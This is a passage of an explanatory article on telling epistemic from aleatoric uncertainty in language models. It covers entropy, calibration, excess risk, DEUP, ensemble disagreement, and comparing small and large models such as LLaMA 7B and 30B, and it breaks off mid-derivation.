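# Separating knowable from unknowable uncertainty by comparing language models of different sizes

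## Why a model's entropy mixes ignorance with real variety in text

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write by using the text so far to compute a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Nearly all the probability may fall on one candidate, or it may spread over dozens, which can happen for two different reasons. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with Vänern, a lake in Sweden. The prompt "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one right continuation, so a model that divides its probability among Sweden, Norway and Finland lacks a fact. But writers could continue "Vänern is" with "the", "a", "located", "deep" and many other words. A model that spreads its probability over these words has described the language correctly, and more training would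 not narrow the spread.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty comes from real variety in what follows. Most predictions contain some of both. A prompt with mainly epistemic uncertainty and a prompt with mainly aleatoric uncertainty can produce equally spread-out probabilities, and then entropy, the usual measure of spread, is the same for both. Ahdritz and colleagues got around this by running a larger model on the same text and checking whether it was still uncertain at the same point. Information theory explains why they needed a second source of information.

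### Entropy, loss and KL divergence

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "DEEPSEEK", which a model receives as D, EEP, SEE and K. A model's vocabulary usually contains tens of thousands of tokens. Given a context, meaning the tokens so far, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities add up to one and form the model's next-token distribution, $q$. To generate text, a program draws a token from $q$, adds it to the context and runs the model again.

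Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is. A token with probability $q(y)$ carries a surprise of $\log_2 1/q(y)$ bits, so a token at one half carries 1 bit and a token at one eighth carries 3. Entropy is the average surprise, with each token weighted by its own probability:

$$H(q) = -\sum_y q(y)\,\log_2 q(y)$$

A distribution that puts all its probability on one token has an entropy of zero. An even choice between two tokens has 1 bit of entropy, and an even choice among eight has 3 bits. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) A model's output entropy is the entropy of its next-token distribution. Anyone who can see the probabilities can compute it without knowing which token came next.

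The true distribution $p$, as distinct from the model's distribution, gives the probability that each token follows the context in the text the model is meant to predict. Nobody can find $p$ by counting continuations, because a long context has usually occurred only once. Developers can instead measure the cross-entropy loss, which at each position in a text is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 1 bit for a token given a probability of one half and 6.6 bits for a token given a probability of one hundredth. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss over a very large body of text.

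For one context, the expected loss splits in two. Adding and subtracting $\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$ gives

$$-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)}_{H(p)} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}}_{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

The first term is the entropy of the true distribution. It does not depend on the model, so no change to the model can lower it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra loss from predicting with $q$ when outcomes follow $p$. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) describes it in terms of data compression, as the average number of extra bits needed to encode samples from $p$ with a code designed for $q$.

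Averaged over contexts, the first term becomes the irreducible loss, which is the lowest average loss any predictor can achieve. The second becomes the model's excess risk, also called reducible loss, which statisticians define for prediction tasks in general. The sum is easy to measure on any text, but neither term is easy to measure separately because both depend on $p$.

### What calibration buys

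A model's output entropy can differ from its expected loss because only the loss depends on which token actually comes next. Suppose the true distribution over two tokens is 90/10 and a model outputs 99/1. Its output entropy is 0.08 bits, but its expected loss is 0.68 bits, because one time in ten the next token is the one it gave a 1% probability, and the loss is then 6.6 bits. Output entropy is a reliable estimate of a model's average loss only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often tokens actually occur.

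The idea comes from weather forecasting. When a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain, it should rain on 70% of those days. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extends this condition to any finite set of outcomes, which includes a language model's vocabulary. Whenever the forecast is the distribution $q$, the outcomes must follow $q$. The paper also splits a forecaster's average score into parts for calibration and information. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) applies the argument to next-token prediction in three steps.

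Let $X$ be a context drawn at random from the text, $Y$ the token that follows it, and $q_X$ the model's prediction. First, gather all the contexts in which the model outputs one particular distribution $q$. If the model is fully calibrated, the next tokens across this group occur with exactly the frequencies in $q$. The average loss within the group is therefore $-\sum_y q(y)\log q(y)$, which is $H(q)$. The same holds for every group, so a fully calibrated model's average loss equals its average output entropy:

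$$L(q) = \mathbb{E}\,[H(q_X)]$$

The second step concerns the conditional mutual information, $I(Y;X\mid q_X)$, which is the average number of bits of information the context provides about the next token beyond what the model's prediction already provides. It equals the average uncertainty about the next token given only the prediction, minus the average uncertainty given both the prediction and the context.

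For a calibrated model, the reader who sees only the prediction has uncertainty that is again $\mathbb{E}[H(q_X)]$, by the grouping argument. The reader who sees both the prediction and the context gains nothing from the prediction, since the model computed it from the context. That reader's uncertainty is therefore $H(Y\mid X)$, the entropy of the next token given the context, which is the irreducible loss.

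Substituting and rearranging is the third step:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[H(q_X)]}_{\text{average output entropy}} = \underbrace{H(Y\mid X)}_{\text{irreducible loss}} + \underbrace{I(Y;X\mid q_X)}_{\text{information the model fails to use}}$$

The left side, which we can observe, is the sum of an aleatoric quantity and an epistemic one. Comparing this with the split of the loss shows that the missing information is also the average KL divergence from the true distribution to the model. For a calibrated model, the excess risk therefore measures only its ignorance of the context.

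Calibration therefore makes the total output entropy accurate but doesn't separate ignorance from real variety. In an extreme case, a model could ignore the context and always output the overall frequencies of tokens in the language. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that this predictor is fully calibrated. Yet it misses everything the context reveals about the next token. Bröcker makes the same observation about a forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day.

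### One bit, three explanations

In a small example, two contexts are equally common, and only two tokens can follow either. The target model, whose uncertainty is in question, treats the contexts alike and gives each token a 50% probability, so its output entropy is 1 bit in both. This output is consistent with three different states of the world, and the model is perfectly calibrated in all three.

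| True distributions in the two contexts | Output entropy | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 and 50/50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 90/10 and 10/90 | 1 bit | 0.469 bits | 0.531 bits |
| 100/0 and 0/100 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

The top row could be two reports of a fair coin toss, each about to continue with "heads" or "tails", with nothing more to learn. The bottom row could be "Malmö lies in Sweden's far", which continues with "south", and "Kiruna lies in Sweden's far", which continues with "north". A model that had learned the geography would have an entropy of zero on both. For the middle row, the entropy of a 90/10 distribution is $0.9\times 0.152 + 0.1\times 3.322 = 0.469$ bits. A 50/50 prediction has a loss of 1 bit whichever word comes next, so the remaining 0.531 bits are the KL divergence.

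The middle row comes from *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026), which uses it to show that perfect calibration can coexist with a severe loss of information. The paper also proves that recalibration, which means passing a model's output through a correcting function, cannot restore what is lost. In the table, both contexts give the function the same pair of numbers, so it must return the same answer for both. Entropy, the top probability and any other score computed from the output distribution alone must likewise be identical in all three rows. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey of the field, reaches the same conclusion about per-token entropy. Telling the rows apart requires another source of information, such as the model's internal activations, its behavior on altered prompts, or another model.

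The identity also holds only on average, so a single token's output entropy is not an upper limit on the real variety at that point. If the true distributions in the example were instead 50/50 and 90/10, a calibrated model that treats the contexts alike would output 70/30 for both, with an entropy of 0.881 bits. The aleatoric part is 1 bit in the first context, which is more than the output entropy, and 0.469 bits in the second. These average 0.735 bits, and adding the average missing information of 0.147 bits gives the total of 0.881 bits (the last digits are rounded).

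### How close real models come

All of this depends on calibration, and there is a good argument that ordinary training produces it. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that if a model were right only 60% of the time when it gave 70%, shifting some probability away in those cases would lower its loss, and training that minimizes the loss should already have made so simple an improvement. Kalai and colleagues make a similar argument using a derivative. They multiply the probabilities of all outputs above some threshold by a common factor and renormalize. The rate at which the loss changes with that factor equals, in size, the model's calibration error at the threshold, so any error means that the loss is not at a minimum.

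Measurements mostly agree. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues took 45 publicly released base models (models that have only been through the initial training on text) and fitted corrections that used only the predicted probabilities. The best corrections lowered the loss on fresh text by less than 0.34%. For the Pythia and Qwen models among them, the average gap between the probability of the top token and how often it was right was roughly 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points. These results are encouraging, but they don't establish full calibration, which is a condition on entire distributions over a large vocabulary. A small gain from one family of corrections shows only that the error is at least that big, and a richer correction might reveal more. Any remaining calibration error adds a third term to the split, which counts as excess risk but isn't information missing from the prediction.

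The identity is safest when a base model is predicting human-written text. The argument doesn't cover post-trained models or text that the model wrote itself. Post-training is the later stage that turns a base model into an assistant through examples and human feedback, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites several studies in which it significantly degraded next-token calibration. To study model-written text, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, let base models with up to 72 billion parameters continue human-written openings for as many as 1,024 tokens. Output entropy per step rose as the text grew longer, well above the models' loss on the human originals, and on stories and encyclopedia text the larger models were hardly better than the small ones. They attribute this to accumulating errors, since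 after an odd token enters the context, the model has to make its next prediction from text unlike anything in its training.

### Sampling under ignorance

The mixture matters because programs generate text by drawing tokens from the model's distribution, and a draw can produce a falsehood when the entropy comes from ignorance. After "Vänern is", any token drawn in proportion to its true frequency begins a sentence that somebody might have written. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", a model that splits its probability evenly among three countries will name a wrong country two times out of three. Researchers call such plausible false statements hallucinations.

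Birthdays are the standard example. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. A calibrated model that lacked the fact and had no reason to prefer any day would spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, giving an entropy of 8.5 bits, all of it epistemic. The entropy is also 8.5 bits at a point in a story where 365 words would fit equally well, but there any of those words would be acceptable. Calibration also doesn't prevent a model from inventing dates. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a calibrated base model must produce errors at about the rate at which facts of this kind occur exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, we should expect at least 20% of the model's statements about birthdays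 to be wrong.

Marking low-probability tokens for users would not reliably expose errors, as Ahdritz and colleagues explain in a plain-language account of their work. If a model writes that Vänern is the largest lake in Finland, and it gave "Finland" a probability of 5%, the low probability is a warning. If it writes "Sweden has beautiful lakes" and gave "lakes" 5%, the low probability means very little, because the other 95% may have gone to "landscapes", "cities" and other words that would not make the sentence false. Suppressing every uncertain token would be worse, since it would also remove the variety that, as *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) notes, keeps a model's writing creative.

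Some of a model's false statements come from errors in its training text rather than from epistemic uncertainty. A model that has learned a popular misconception can repeat it with probability near one and output entropy near zero. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge false training data as a separate source of hallucinations, though they expect most to come from sampling where the model lacks knowledge.

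## Defining epistemic uncertainty as excess risk

Comparing models requires a definition of epistemic uncertainty that gives a number for each context. *DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) proposes defining it as excess risk, which applies to any prediction task with a loss.

Let $x$ be an input, $Y$ the outcome that follows it, $f(x)$ a model's prediction and $\ell$ the loss. The pointwise risk is the loss the model should expect at that input:

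$$R(f,x) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,\ell(Y, f(x)) \mid X = x\,]$$

The Bayes predictor makes the prediction with the lowest expected loss at every input, which requires knowing the true distribution. Its pointwise risk is the Bayes risk, $A(x)$, and this measures aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder is the model's excess risk, which measures epistemic uncertainty:

$$\mathrm{ER}(f,x) = R(f,x) - A(x)$$

Excess risk is zero where the model does as well as any predictor could, and positive elsewhere.

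Squared error is the simplest case. Suppose tomorrow's temperature, given today's weather, has a mean of 20 degrees and a standard deviation of 3. The Bayes predictor predicts 20 and has an expected squared error of 9, the variance. A model that predicts 22 has an expected squared error of $9 + (22-20)^2 = 13$, so its excess risk is 4. In general, the excess risk is the squared distance between the prediction and the true mean.

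Under log loss, the prediction is a distribution $q$, and the Bayes predictor outputs the true distribution $p$. The Bayes risk is then the entropy $H(p)$, and the excess risk is $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, as in the earlier split of the cross-entropy loss.

Both are examples of a general rule. Kotelevskii and Panov (2024), in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, consider losses whose expected value is lowest only when the forecaster reports the true distribution. Each such loss corresponds to a convex function $G$, and its excess risk is a Bregman divergence, which is how far $G$ lies, at the true distribution, above its tangent at the model's prediction. When $G$ is the negative entropy, this is the KL divergence.

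The amount of epistemic uncertainty depends on the choice of loss. In the table below, the true distribution over two tokens is 90/10 and the model outputs 70/30. The Brier score is the squared error between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, and zero-one loss counts how often the top choice is wrong.

| Loss | Pointwise risk | Bayes risk | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.637 bits | 0.469 bits | 0.168 bits |
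| Brier score | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Zero-one loss | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

Under zero-one loss, the model has no epistemic uncertainty because it already picks the same token as the Bayes predictor. The amount of epistemic uncertainty therefore depends on whether the goal is only to pick the most likely token or to assign accurate probabilities.

Excess risk is also high when a model is confidently wrong, even though its output entropy is low. If a model assigns probabilities of 99% and 1% to two outcomes whose true probabilities are 1% and 99%, its output entropy is 0.08 bits and its excess risk is 6.5 bits.

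### Which way the divergence runs

The KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments, and researchers have used both orders. Excess risk under log loss is the forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, which scores the model $q$ on outcomes drawn from the true distribution $p$. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, scores outcomes drawn from the model by how plausible they are under the true distribution. In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) favor the reverse order and credit Schweighofer and colleagues with proposing the corresponding cross-entropy as a measure of total uncertainty.

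The two orders can rank models differently. Suppose writers complete "The capital of Bolivia is" with Sucre and La Paz equally often (Sucre is the constitutional capital and La Paz is the seat of government), and with Lima 1% of the time.

| | Sucre | La Paz | Lima | $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | | |
| Model A | 1% | 98% | 1% | 2.30 bits | 0.91 bits |
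| Model B | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.51 bits | 1.31 bits |

Model A gives almost no probability to a good answer, and the forward divergence penalizes this heavily. Model B gives a third of its probability to a false answer, and the reverse divergence penalizes that more, so Alamri and colleagues connect the reverse divergence with hallucination.

Still, the forward order is much more practical, because developers can measure the cross-entropy loss on human-written text and then need to estimate only the Bayes risk. The reverse order requires the true probability of words the model generates, which a corpus rarely provides. The order doesn't matter for squared error, since the distance between two means is the same in both directions.

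### Training a second model to predict the first one's errors

DEUP stands for Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction, and it estimates excess risk in three steps. First, run the finished model on examples it did not see in training and record its loss on each. Second, train another predictor, $e$, to forecast that loss from the input. Third, subtract an estimate $a$ of the Bayes risk:

$$u(x) = e(x) - a(x)$$

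A single recorded loss is a noisy estimate of the pointwise risk because it depends on which outcome occurred. The second predictor minimizes squared error, which is lowest in expectation when it predicts the mean loss. With enough examples, $e(x)$ therefore approaches the average loss at inputs like $x$. These examples must be new to the model. Its losses on its own training data are too low, and a second predictor trained on them would learn to underestimate uncertainty.

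The third step, estimating the Bayes risk, is harder. Lahlou and colleagues point out that it is zero in a noiseless task. If someone can repeat a measurement at the same input, the variance among the outcomes is an estimate of the Bayes risk, and biologists routinely run replicate experiments for this purpose. When neither applies, Lahlou and colleagues set $a$ to zero and use $e$ alone. Because the Bayes risk is never negative, $e$ is then an upper bound on the excess risk, provided $e$ is accurate.

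An upper bound can still rank inputs correctly if the Bayes risk is about the same everywhere, but for text it varies enormously. Even a perfect model would have a high loss after "Vänern is", so ranking by $e$ would place that context among those with the highest estimated epistemic uncertainty. Text also rarely contains repeated outcomes for the same context, and the *DEUP* paper leaves estimating the Bayes risk without them to future work.

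Most of the paper's evidence therefore concerns the second step. In one experiment, the main model was an 18-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The test images were photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of those classes. To give the error predictor unfamiliar examples, the researchers trained copies of the classifier on eight classes and recorded their losses on the other two. The rank correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual loss on the house numbers was 0.426 for DEUP, 0.381 for an ensemble of five networks, and 0.287 for dropout, which reruns one network with random parts switched off. With a 50-layer classifier, the figures were 0.465, 0.401 and 0.312.

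The error predictor's performance depended heavily on its input features. The best version received an estimate of how common similar images were in the training data, a measure of how much a probabilistic model's predictions varied for that image, and a flag for whether the image was a training example, but not the image itself. A version given only the image reached 0.352, which is worse than the ensemble. DEUP was also no better than the ensemble at telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images. Both had an AUC of 0.933, meaning that a random house number received a higher uncertainty than a random CIFAR-10 image 93.3% of the time.

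A second experiment tested DEUP on predicting how well pairs of cancer drugs work together. DEUP's uncertainty estimates had a correlation of 0.47 with the size of the model's errors, compared with 0.30 for an ensemble of three models. Intervals meant to contain 68% of the results contained 36% with DEUP and 11% with the ensemble, so DEUP was much less overconfident but still far from calibrated.

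Neither experiment subtracted a Bayes risk. The paper's searches for the maximum of a synthetic function didn't need to, because those functions have no noise, so $e$ estimates the excess risk directly. On a ten-dimensional function with many false peaks, a search guided by DEUP consistently found the true maximum in three runs, while a standard method got stuck. Only a one-dimensional demonstration estimated the noise and subtracted it. The experiments are decent evidence that a second predictor can learn where a model goes wrong, but they provide little evidence about the subtraction, which is the difficult part for language.

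### When all the models agree and are wrong

A more common approach is to train several models and treat their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. Lahlou and colleagues object that this misses any error the models share. A model may have excess risk because it had too little training data to identify the best predictor in its family, or because no predictor in the family matches the Bayes predictor, a condition called misspecification. Disagreement reflects the first cause but can miss the second entirely.

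For example, let the truth be $y = x^2$, with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, and let the family consist of straight lines. With plenty of data, every fitted line approaches the flat line $y = 1/3$, so the variance between models approaches zero. At $x = 1$, the truth is 1 but the models all predict about 1/3, an excess risk of about 0.44. More data of the same kind would bring their predictions closer together without reducing this error.

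The *DEUP* paper argues that neural networks can be misspecified even though they can represent almost any function, because limited training time, early stopping and the tendencies of the training algorithm keep a network from using all of its capacity. Training can therefore reach only some of the functions a network can represent, and every network in an ensemble can fail in the same way.

Disagreement between models can underestimate their excess risk even without misspecification. Futami, Iwata and colleagues (2022), in *Excess risk analysis for epistemic uncertainty with application to variational inference*, study squared error in a family that contains the true regression function. They prove that the average excess risk of the individual models equals the excess risk of their averaged prediction plus the variance of their predictions. The variance is therefore only a lower bound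 on the average excess risk, because it omits the excess risk of the averaged prediction.

### Excess risk under a model's own beliefs

Bayesian statisticians had a different reason for using disagreement, which also leads to an excess risk. Aolin Xu and Maxim Raginsky defined the minimum excess risk in work that Futami and colleagues build on. Xu and Raginsky assume that the model family is correct and that the true parameters are drawn from a known prior distribution. The minimum excess risk is the lowest expected loss achievable from the training data minus the lowest achievable when the true parameters are known. Under log loss, it equals the mutual information between the parameters and the next outcome, given the data.

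For example, if a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best forecast before any flips is 50/50, with an expected loss of 1 bit. Someone who knew the bias would have an expected loss of 0.721 bits, so the minimum excess risk is 0.279 bits. It falls to 0.197 bits after one flip and 0.056 bits after ten. In many practical settings, the minimum excess risk is at most of order $\ln N / N$ for $N$ training examples.

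Minimum excess risk describes a learning problem, averaged over everything that might be true, while the excess risk in DEUP describes one trained model in the actual world. Excess risk at a single input measures how wrong the model is, which can differ from how unsure it should be. Suppose a fair coin lands heads once and tails once, and the learner forecasts 50/50. Its excess risk is zero because the forecast is exactly right. But the learner was lucky, since two flips are too few to justify confidence, and the minimum excess risk after two flips is still 0.153 bits.

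Xu and Raginsky's assumptions rarely hold for neural networks, because the model family may be wrong and nobody can exactly compute the posterior distribution (the weight that the data give to each possible parameter setting). Futami and colleagues therefore define a Bayesian excess risk that uses an approximate posterior. They treat one parameter setting drawn from it as the truth, and compute how much worse the posterior-averaged prediction does than a predictor that uses the drawn setting. This excess risk equals the usual mutual-information measure of disagreement for log loss and the variance for squared error, so disagreement is also an excess risk, computed as if one of the models were the truth.

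Kotelevskii and Panov turn this substitution into a family of measures. The formula for excess risk has one slot for the true distribution and one for the prediction, and either slot can hold an individual model or the average of all of them:

- An individual model in both slots gives the expected pairwise divergence.
- An individual model as the truth and the average as the prediction gives the mutual information under log loss.
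- The average as the truth and an individual model as the prediction gives the reverse mutual information.
- The average in both slots gives zero.

They tested these measures on ensembles of 20 image classifiers, and the results depended on how good the substitute for the true distribution was. When they trained on CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes of photographs) and tried to detect blurred versions of the same images, the estimated excess risk had an AUC of 0.776 and the estimated Bayes risk 0.714. When they tried to detect images of house numbers, the order reversed, with 0.740 for excess risk and 0.849 for Bayes risk. They suggest that a house number has no meaningful true distribution over a hundred unrelated classes, so the ensemble approximates it poorly. Averaging over more measures wouldn't fix that. A larger language model can also substitute for the true distribution, and the quality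 of the estimates will again depend on how good a substitute it is.

### Does low loss reward honest uncertainty?

One could try to get a model's beliefs by training a network to output them. Such a second-order predictor outputs a distribution over distributions. For a coin, this could be a distribution over the chance of heads that peaks near 70% and ranges from 50% to 90%. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) prove that the standard training losses don't reward such a predictor for reporting its beliefs accurately.

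The argument starts from the fact that common losses are convex. Suppose that 7 flips in 10 have come up heads. A learner that puts all its belief on 70% has an average log loss of 0.881 bits. If it splits its belief evenly between 60% and 80%, and training averages the two losses, the average is 0.917 bits. Splitting its belief raises the loss by 0.036 bits, so training pushes the learner toward certainty. It would end up equally certain after 7,000 heads in 10,000 flips, when certainty would be far more reasonable.

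Developers often add a penalty for straying from a uniform belief. In simulations with a fair coin, Bengs and colleagues found that the strength of this penalty largely determined the reported uncertainty. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the belief, which ranges from zero bits for certainty to 9.97 bits for complete ignorance. With a very weak penalty, the entropy was zero after 10 flips. With a strong one, it was still 4.87 bits after 100,000 flips. This problem arises because the data contain only heads and tails, with no correct belief to compare with the learner's.

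This objection doesn't directly apply to excess risk, because DEUP's second predictor outputs an ordinary number, and each training example includes an observed loss to compare it with. Bengs and colleagues list an early version of DEUP as a separate approach from the one they criticize. Lahlou and colleagues also reply that their error predictor receives features describing the training set, so its estimates can change as the data grow.

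Once we fix the loss and the true distribution, excess risk has a correct value, so we can train and test an estimator of it. A critic might say that the reply changes the subject, and that complaint has some merit. The lucky coin forecaster shows what the definition gives up. The second predictor can also be wrong, without warning, in places where it has seen few errors.

### Reducible by which resource?

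Textbooks often describe epistemic uncertainty as the reducible kind. Alamri and colleagues argue that this is incomplete until one asks "reducible by provision of which resource?" They use a standard split of excess risk from statistical learning theory. Let $R$ now be the risk averaged over inputs, $q$ the model we have, $q_n$ the model in its family that best fits the $n$ training examples, and $q_*$ the best model in the family for the true distribution $p$. Then

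$$R(q) - R(p) = \underbrace{R(q) - R(q_n)}_{\text{optimization error}} + \underbrace{R(q_n) - R(q_*)}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{R(q_*) - R(p)}_{\text{approximation error}}$$

Optimization error arises because training stops before finding the best fit, and more computation can reduce it. It can be negative, since the best fit to the training data isn't always the best predictor. Estimation error comes from having limited data. Approximation error comes from the limits of the family, and a larger or more flexible model can reduce it. *DEUP* uses similar terms differently, with "approximation uncertainty" referring to limited data and computation, and "model uncertainty" to the limits of the family.

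Alamri and colleagues demonstrated the split on an artificial task with two classes and a curved boundary between them, where they knew the true probabilities. They fitted logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary, and a neural network that could represent the curve. As the training data grew, the network's predictions approached the true probabilities. The logistic regression's predictions settled at a fixed distance from them and remained more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted. Someone who only added data would conclude that the leftover uncertainty was noise.

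A second experiment varied the network's width. With 20,000 examples, networks of one or two hidden units had the same kind of leftover uncertainty, and widening them removed it. With 200 examples, wider networks were more confident, but past an intermediate width their predictions were also further from the truth. In the first experiment, more data made the flexible network less confident and more accurate. A change in a model's output entropy is therefore not enough to tell whether the model has improved.

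A comparison across sizes can therefore detect only part of the excess risk. A small and a large language model trained on the same text have the same Bayes risk in any context, so the difference between their expected losses is the difference between their excess risks. The larger model has more capacity and has usually been trained with more computation, so the comparison can reveal errors that extra capacity and computation remove, but not errors caused by information missing from the shared text. If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training data, both models will spread their probability across the days of the year, and the uncertainty will look aleatoric even though a civil registry could provide the date. Developers often train larger models on more text as well. The difference in loss then also includes some estimation error, so comparing the models no longer shows which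 resource reduced the loss.

### More data of the wrong kind

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) bases a proof on this sort of blind spot. Its setup is equivalent to a machine with two buttons. Each press of the left button shows the result of a new fair coin flip. A hidden switch, set in advance by a fair coin flip, determines whether the right button always shows heads or always shows tails. The model trains only on presses of the left button and must predict what the right button will show.

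The usual measure of epistemic uncertainty is the mutual information between the hidden switch and the answer. Here it is 1 bit, which is all of the uncertainty, and it stays at 1 bit however many left-button presses the learner sees. This contradicts the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that more training data would remove, which here is zero. Yet a single press of the right button would remove this uncertainty. Young concludes that there are three kinds: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data can reduce, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from a different source can reduce.

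One defense is that "reducible" always meant reducible in principle, by some data or other. Alamri and colleagues report a defense of this kind by Sale and colleagues, who hold that the line between the two uncertainties depends on what a stated setup allows to change. Young accepts that this removes the contradiction but regards it as conceding the point, because whether an uncertainty is reducible then depends on how data is collected. Young adds that working systems still rely on the stricter definition. Some respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more of the usual data, which would achieve nothing in this example. Even if the training set included a few right-button presses, the problem would remain, because the number of examples needed grows in inverse proportion to the share of these presses.

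Excess risk works well as a definition in this example. In a noisier version, the right button agrees with the switch 90% of the time. Each machine's true probabilities are then either 90/10 or 10/90, and a learner that answers 50/50 has an excess risk of 0.531 bits (0.368 nats) in both cases. Excess risk is harder to measure, because DEUP would need recorded errors on the right button and repeated presses to establish the Bayes risk.

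Disagreement between networks fails to measure the epistemic uncertainty here. When Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on this version, their mutual information fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 nats at the end, while the correct value stayed at 0.368 nats. The networks had all learned to answer 50/50, which is the best anyone can do without touching the right button. A larger network trained in the same way would also answer 50/50, so comparing the small networks with it would find no epistemic uncertainty.

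## Putting a larger model in place of the true distribution

Excess risk at a context depends on the true distribution, which nobody can observe. Ahdritz and colleagues put a larger model in its place. They assume that larger models, trained with more computation, are closer to the true distribution and have less epistemic uncertainty. When the target model's uncertainty about the next token is high and the larger model's is low, they treat the target's uncertainty as epistemic. When both are high, they treat it as approximately aleatoric.

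Their evidence for the assumption is the scaling laws, which describe how steadily loss falls as developers add parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), data and computation. Because the irreducible loss is the same for every model, a lower average loss on the same text means a lower average excess risk. This is a good reason to trust the larger model on average, but it doesn't establish that the larger model is closer to the true distribution at any particular token.

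### Where two LLaMA models differ

Ahdritz and colleagues illustrated the idea with LLaMA, a family of models that Meta released in 2023. They fed Wikipedia passages to the versions with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters and compared the two output entropies at every token. Both models read the same human-written text, so a bad guess at one token did not affect the context for the next. Where the entropies differed by more than 2 bits, the researchers also printed the 7B model's top three guesses. The tokens on which the 30B model had almost no entropy and the 7B model had high entropy tended to be dates, people's names and technical vocabulary.

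In two other examples from the paper, the 30B model was sure how to continue the text and the 7B model was unsure. One was "Rethymniak", a fragment of a Greek football club's name. The other was "the 36 members of the Landtag of the", from an article about a 1924 election in the German state of Anhalt.

This was an inspection of selected passages by eye, so it gives no rates. But researchers who study reading have found much the same pattern when comparing the time people spend on each word with a model's loss on it, which they call surprisal. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (2022), names stood out among the words that larger models predicted especially well. On these words, average surprisal typically differed by more than 2 bits between the smallest and largest models, a wider gap than over the whole text. The explanation is that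 a name often spans several tokens, and the first largely determines the rest, as "Elvis" does "Presley".

The gap between larger and smaller models also depends on how rare a token is. *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (2024) follows models of several sizes through training. In the first 256 steps, all of them mainly learned to predict common tokens. From about step 2,000 the larger models predicted better than the smaller ones, and by the end of training the gap was widest on the rarest tokens. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) describes the associations that large models learn for rare words as "superhumanly complex". A token can therefore look like a free choice to a person and still be predictable, which makes intuition a poor check on the reference model.

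### Three measures

Let $q$ be the target's next-token distribution at some context, $r$ the reference's, and $y$ the token that actually came next. Three quantities can describe the comparison:

$$H(r) = -\sum_{y} r(y)\log_2 r(y) \qquad\text{(reference entropy)}$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,q) = \sum_{y} r(y)\log_2\frac{r(y)}{q(y)} \qquad\text{(KL from reference to target)}$$

$$\Delta(y) = \log_2\frac{1}{q(y)} - \log_2\frac{1}{r(y)} = \log_2\frac{r(y)}{q(y)} \qquad\text{(loss difference)}$$

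Ahdritz and colleagues use the reference entropy, mainly because it is simple. They also tried its logarithm and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence, and saw no need to switch. But entropy ignores which token the reference ranks as more likely. If the target gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the reference gives them 0.1 and 0.9, their entropies are identical, although the KL divergence between them is 2.54 bits. Ahdritz and colleagues look only at tokens where the target is uncertain, and they rely on calibration to make confident mistakes rare.

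The KL divergence does reflect that kind of disagreement. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use it to estimate the excess risk of individual contexts, averaging over the members of an ensemble. The KL divergence is the formula for excess risk with the reference in place of the true distribution, and they note that it equals the excess risk if outcomes follow the reference.

The loss difference uses the real text as well as the two models. It is therefore noisy at a single token, but it comes with a guarantee that the other two measures lack.

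### Why the loss difference is a safe estimate

Each model's expected loss is the entropy of the true distribution $p$ plus the model's own excess risk. Subtracting one from the other removes the entropy:

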